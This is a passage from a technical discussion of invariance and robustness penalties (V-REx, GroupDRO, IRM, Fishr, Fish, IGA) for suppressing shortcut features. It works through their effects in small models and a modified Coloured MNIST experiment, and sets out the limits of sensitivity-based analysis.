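The variance penalty can also keep a network from learning a true cause. In the three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues, X1 causes Y, and both c_e and q_e equal 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For a model that uses only X1, the variance is 25(1 − β)²(w² + θ²), which is zero at the correct weight, β = 1. When w and θ are near zero, it acts as strong weight decay. With μ = 0.1 and λ above about 0.3, a network that starts with very small weights stays at zero, although the objective is much lower at β = 1. A calculation near zero therefore shows whether a feature can start to grow, but not whether there is a better solution further away.

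### V-REx and GroupDRO

V-REx compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the environments' losses to their sum:

Σ_e L_e + λ · Var(L_1, …, L_d)

Penalising differences in loss between environments can raise the loss in the best environment to match the others. In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label better in one training environment than in the other, so a model that uses colour has unequal losses and is penalised. Krueger and colleagues prove that in a linear causal model, equal losses across three different interventions on each input identify the causal weights if the noise in the target stays the same.

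In the two-weight model, if the environments have the same q_e and equal losses when β = 0, the variance of their losses is V_c β², so V-REx is a quadratic penalty. With signals of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives β = 0.4/(1 + 0.02λ), so λ must be 150 to reduce the shortcut weight β to 0.1.

If the losses at β = 0 differ, V-REx also has a quadratic effect, which can discourage or encourage the shortcut. V-REx encourages a shortcut that is most useful in the environment with the highest loss, because using it helps equalise the losses. This is a serious weakness when one environment's loss is higher only because it is noisier. In the linear tests of Arjovsky and colleagues, V-REx performed poorly when the noise in the target varied between environments, while IRM succeeded.

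GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

During training, GroupDRO gradually shifts weight towards groups with high loss. If the groups are the two environments above, the worst is the one where the signal is 0.4. GroupDRO ends up training on that environment alone, and β falls from 0.4 to 0.3. β then stays at 0.3 because the shortcut still helps in that environment. In Krueger and colleagues' test on Coloured MNIST, worst-case training reached 22.3 per cent accuracy in the new environment, against 17.1 for ERM and 68.7 for V-REx, though they note that some of the results involved tuning on the test set.

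GroupDRO does much better if one group contradicts the shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed a group for each combination of label and suspected shortcut. In a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. The smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

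With standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both fitted the training set almost perfectly and scored 41.1 per cent on the worst test group. With much stronger weight decay, neither could fit the whole training set, and ERM scored 37.8 per cent while GroupDRO scored 86.7. GroupDRO has little to improve when every group's training loss is already close to zero. GroupDRO also requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance and label it in the training data.

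### IRM, Fishr and Fish

The IRMv1 penalty in this model is the average of β²(q_e β − c_e)². For small β, this is approximately β² times the average of c_e². With signals of 0.6 and 0.4, that average is 0.26, of which only 0.01 comes from the difference between the environments. For a feature with a signal of 0.5 in both, the average is 0.25, so the penalty is almost the same. IRMv1 therefore penalizes stable features and shortcuts almost equally until their weights are larger. The next term in the penalty is negative if c_e is positive, so Wang, He and Cui predict that the shortcut's influence may rise and fall as the penalty strength grows, with sudden drops at high strengths.

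Fishr penalizes differences between environments in the variance of per-example gradients. Each example's gradient with respect to θ contains a factor of w, so the variance contains w² and the squared difference between environments contains w⁴. Fishr's penalty is therefore mainly quartic in w and should shrink a shortcut gradually.

Fish's reward for a large inner product can have the opposite effect. Near zero, the reward for environments A and B adds

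−λ · c_A c_B · (w² + θ²)

to the objective. If the signals have opposite signs, this works like extra weight decay and suppresses the feature. If they have the same sign, as with a shortcut that helps in both environments, it cancels some of the existing weight decay and strengthens the shortcut. With signals of 0.6 and 0.4 and μ = 0.1, it cancels all of it at λ ≈ 0.21. For very large weights, the reward also outgrows the squared error, so the objective has no lowest value for any positive λ.

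The predictions of Wang, He and Cui for these methods are:

| Method | Main effect near zero | Predicted result as the strength rises |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | Quadratic | Eliminates the shortcut at a finite strength |
| Fishr | Quartic | Shrinks it continuously |
| V-REx | Quartic if the losses at β = 0 are equal | Shrinks it, possibly with a small remainder |
| IRM | Quartic, followed by terms of both signs | May rise and fall, with sharp drops |
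| GroupDRO | Changes the weight of each environment | Shrinks it to a level above zero |
| Fish | Quadratic, of either sign | Suppresses some directions, then becomes unstable |

By the same reasoning, methods that match the average features across environments belong with IGA, and methods that match only the covariances belong with Fishr. DANN should be erratic because its penalty depends on the current state of the second network.

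### Tests in small networks

The first test measured how strong a shortcut's signal had to be before the two-weight model began to learn it. The measured thresholds matched the calculated ones to within 0.000005. This mainly confirms the algebra, since the test used the same model as the calculation and exact averages instead of samples.

Wang, He and Cui used finite samples to estimate the threshold strength at which each of several quadratic penalties removes a shortcut. They fitted a line to the shortcut's declining influence and extended it to zero, without using the theoretical threshold in the fit. The estimates tracked the theoretical values. However, 24 of the 52 settings had too few usable points. The researchers chose 20 of the other 28 for the published plot, using target values of the theoretical threshold. The plot is therefore good evidence for the formula under favourable conditions,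 but it does not show how often such estimates succeed.

The broader comparison used a stable feature, a shortcut and four noise features in four environments. The shortcut's relation to the label reversed in the test environments. IGA suppressed the shortcut at a finite penalty strength, although its curve differed somewhat from the predicted shape. Fishr and V-REx shrank the shortcut gradually, and GroupDRO left a constant amount of it. IRM's curve was not monotonic. For Fish, the researchers used the inner-product reward directly instead of Shi and colleagues' algorithm, and they stopped each curve when training became unstable.

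Penalties damaged the stable feature at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The feature's true average was the same in every environment, but sampling error made the measured averages differ. For a penalty that matches average features, the stable feature's apparent sensitivity was 0.0286 with 256 examples and 0.0005 with 8,192, while the shortcut's was above 5 at both sample sizes.

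This small error can remove the stable feature entirely. With a signal of 0.6 for the stable feature and weight decay of 0.2, the equilibrium formula predicts that an apparent sensitivity of 0.0286 is enough to do so at a penalty strength of 100, once the shortcut has gone. With 8,192 examples, it predicts that the stable feature keeps about 94 per cent of the influence it would have if it were the only feature and there were no penalty. The range of useful penalty strengths therefore widens as the environments' statistics become more accurate.

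On the larger samples, networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units showed the same broad patterns. They differed in the penalty strengths at which the changes occurred and in how they behaved under very strong penalties. So the theory can indicate what kind of curve to expect from a method, but someone using a new network still has to find the right strength.

### A bright corner on MNIST

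In an image experiment, Wang, He and Cui kept the digit task and label noise of Coloured MNIST but replaced colour with a bright patch in the upper left corner. The patch predicted the label well in all four training environments, but its correlation with the label was reversed in the test data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that identified every digit correctly would score 0.75 on the noisy labels.

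In one version, every environment contained the same digit images with the same flipped labels, so only the patches differed. In the other, the environments contained different but closely matched images. The table gives the test AUC at selected strengths, along with how strongly the output responded to the patch, relative to ERM:

| Method | Test AUC, same images | Response to patch, same images | Test AUC, different images | Response to patch, different images |
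|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.215 | 100% | 0.217 | 100% |
| V-REx | 0.735 | 0.6% | 0.545 | 8.8% |
| Fishr | 0.735 | 0.8% | 0.552 | 15% |

Both penalties came close to ideal performance with the same images but were only slightly better than guessing with different ones. A Fishr penalty ten times stronger reduced the response to the patch to 1.3 per cent, but the network also became worse at recognising digits, and the test AUC stayed at 0.543. Each environment in the version with different images also had only a quarter as many training images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of different images from that of smaller samples.

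The version with different images is much closer to real data, where no two hospitals scan the same patients. IGA also damaged digit recognition at relatively low penalty strengths even with identical images, although in theory it is one of the methods that eliminate shortcuts. A method that can eliminate a shortcut may still damage the mechanism. The V-REx and Fishr results in the table come from strengths between 1,000 and 30 million, and a user without test data would still need a way to find a suitable strength.

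### What sensitivity leaves out

The equilibrium formula is exact only for squared error with the two idealised penalties. For the other methods, Wang, He and Cui expand the objective around zero. This expansion predicts whether a feature can start to grow and how large it becomes just past the threshold. It is less reliable for a shortcut that a network already uses heavily.

The idealised penalties also require γ to be known. The researchers acknowledge that data from finitely many environments do not determine it without further assumptions. For instance, a shortcut that is equally reliable in every training environment has a measured sensitivity of zero, so neither penalty affects it. The model takes the sensitivities as given, so they have to come from knowledge of how the environments differ.

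Even correct sensitivities for individual features are not enough if the mechanism depends on a combination of them. Suppose the brightness of a spot on a scan indicates disease but also varies with the scanner, and the brightness of an empty corner varies with the scanner alone. Neither measurement is stable, but subtracting the corner from the spot removes the scanner's effect. Wang, He and Cui tested a similar case:

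X₁ = 0.6Y + s + noise

X₂ = −s + noise

where s differs between environments. The sum X₁ + X₂ does not contain s. A penalty on each feature separately, proportional to β₁² + β₂², treats both as unstable and destroyed the useful combination in their experiment while suppressing a separate shortcut. A penalty proportional to (β₁ − β₂)² is zero when the two weights are equal, so it preserved the combination. The researchers could build this second penalty only because they knew how s entered both features. None of the standard methods they tried consistently kept the combination and removed the shortcut.

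The effect of the penalty also depends on which weights it compares. If w = (1, 1) and θ = (1, 2), a penalty on the difference between the two entries of w is zero, but the influences β are 1 and 2, so s does not cancel. Penalising the difference in β avoids this.

Comparing gradient signs does not solve the problem either. The experiment has four environments, two with s² = 0.2 and two with s² = 1.8. In a plain linear model, once X₁ was in use, gradient descent would initially increase the weight on X₂ in all four. But a unanimous AND-mask would stop the increase at a sixth of X₁'s weight, which is the optimum for the two environments with s² = 0.2. For the same weight on X₁, ordinary training would raise X₂'s weight to half of X₁'s and so cancel more of the scanner's effect.
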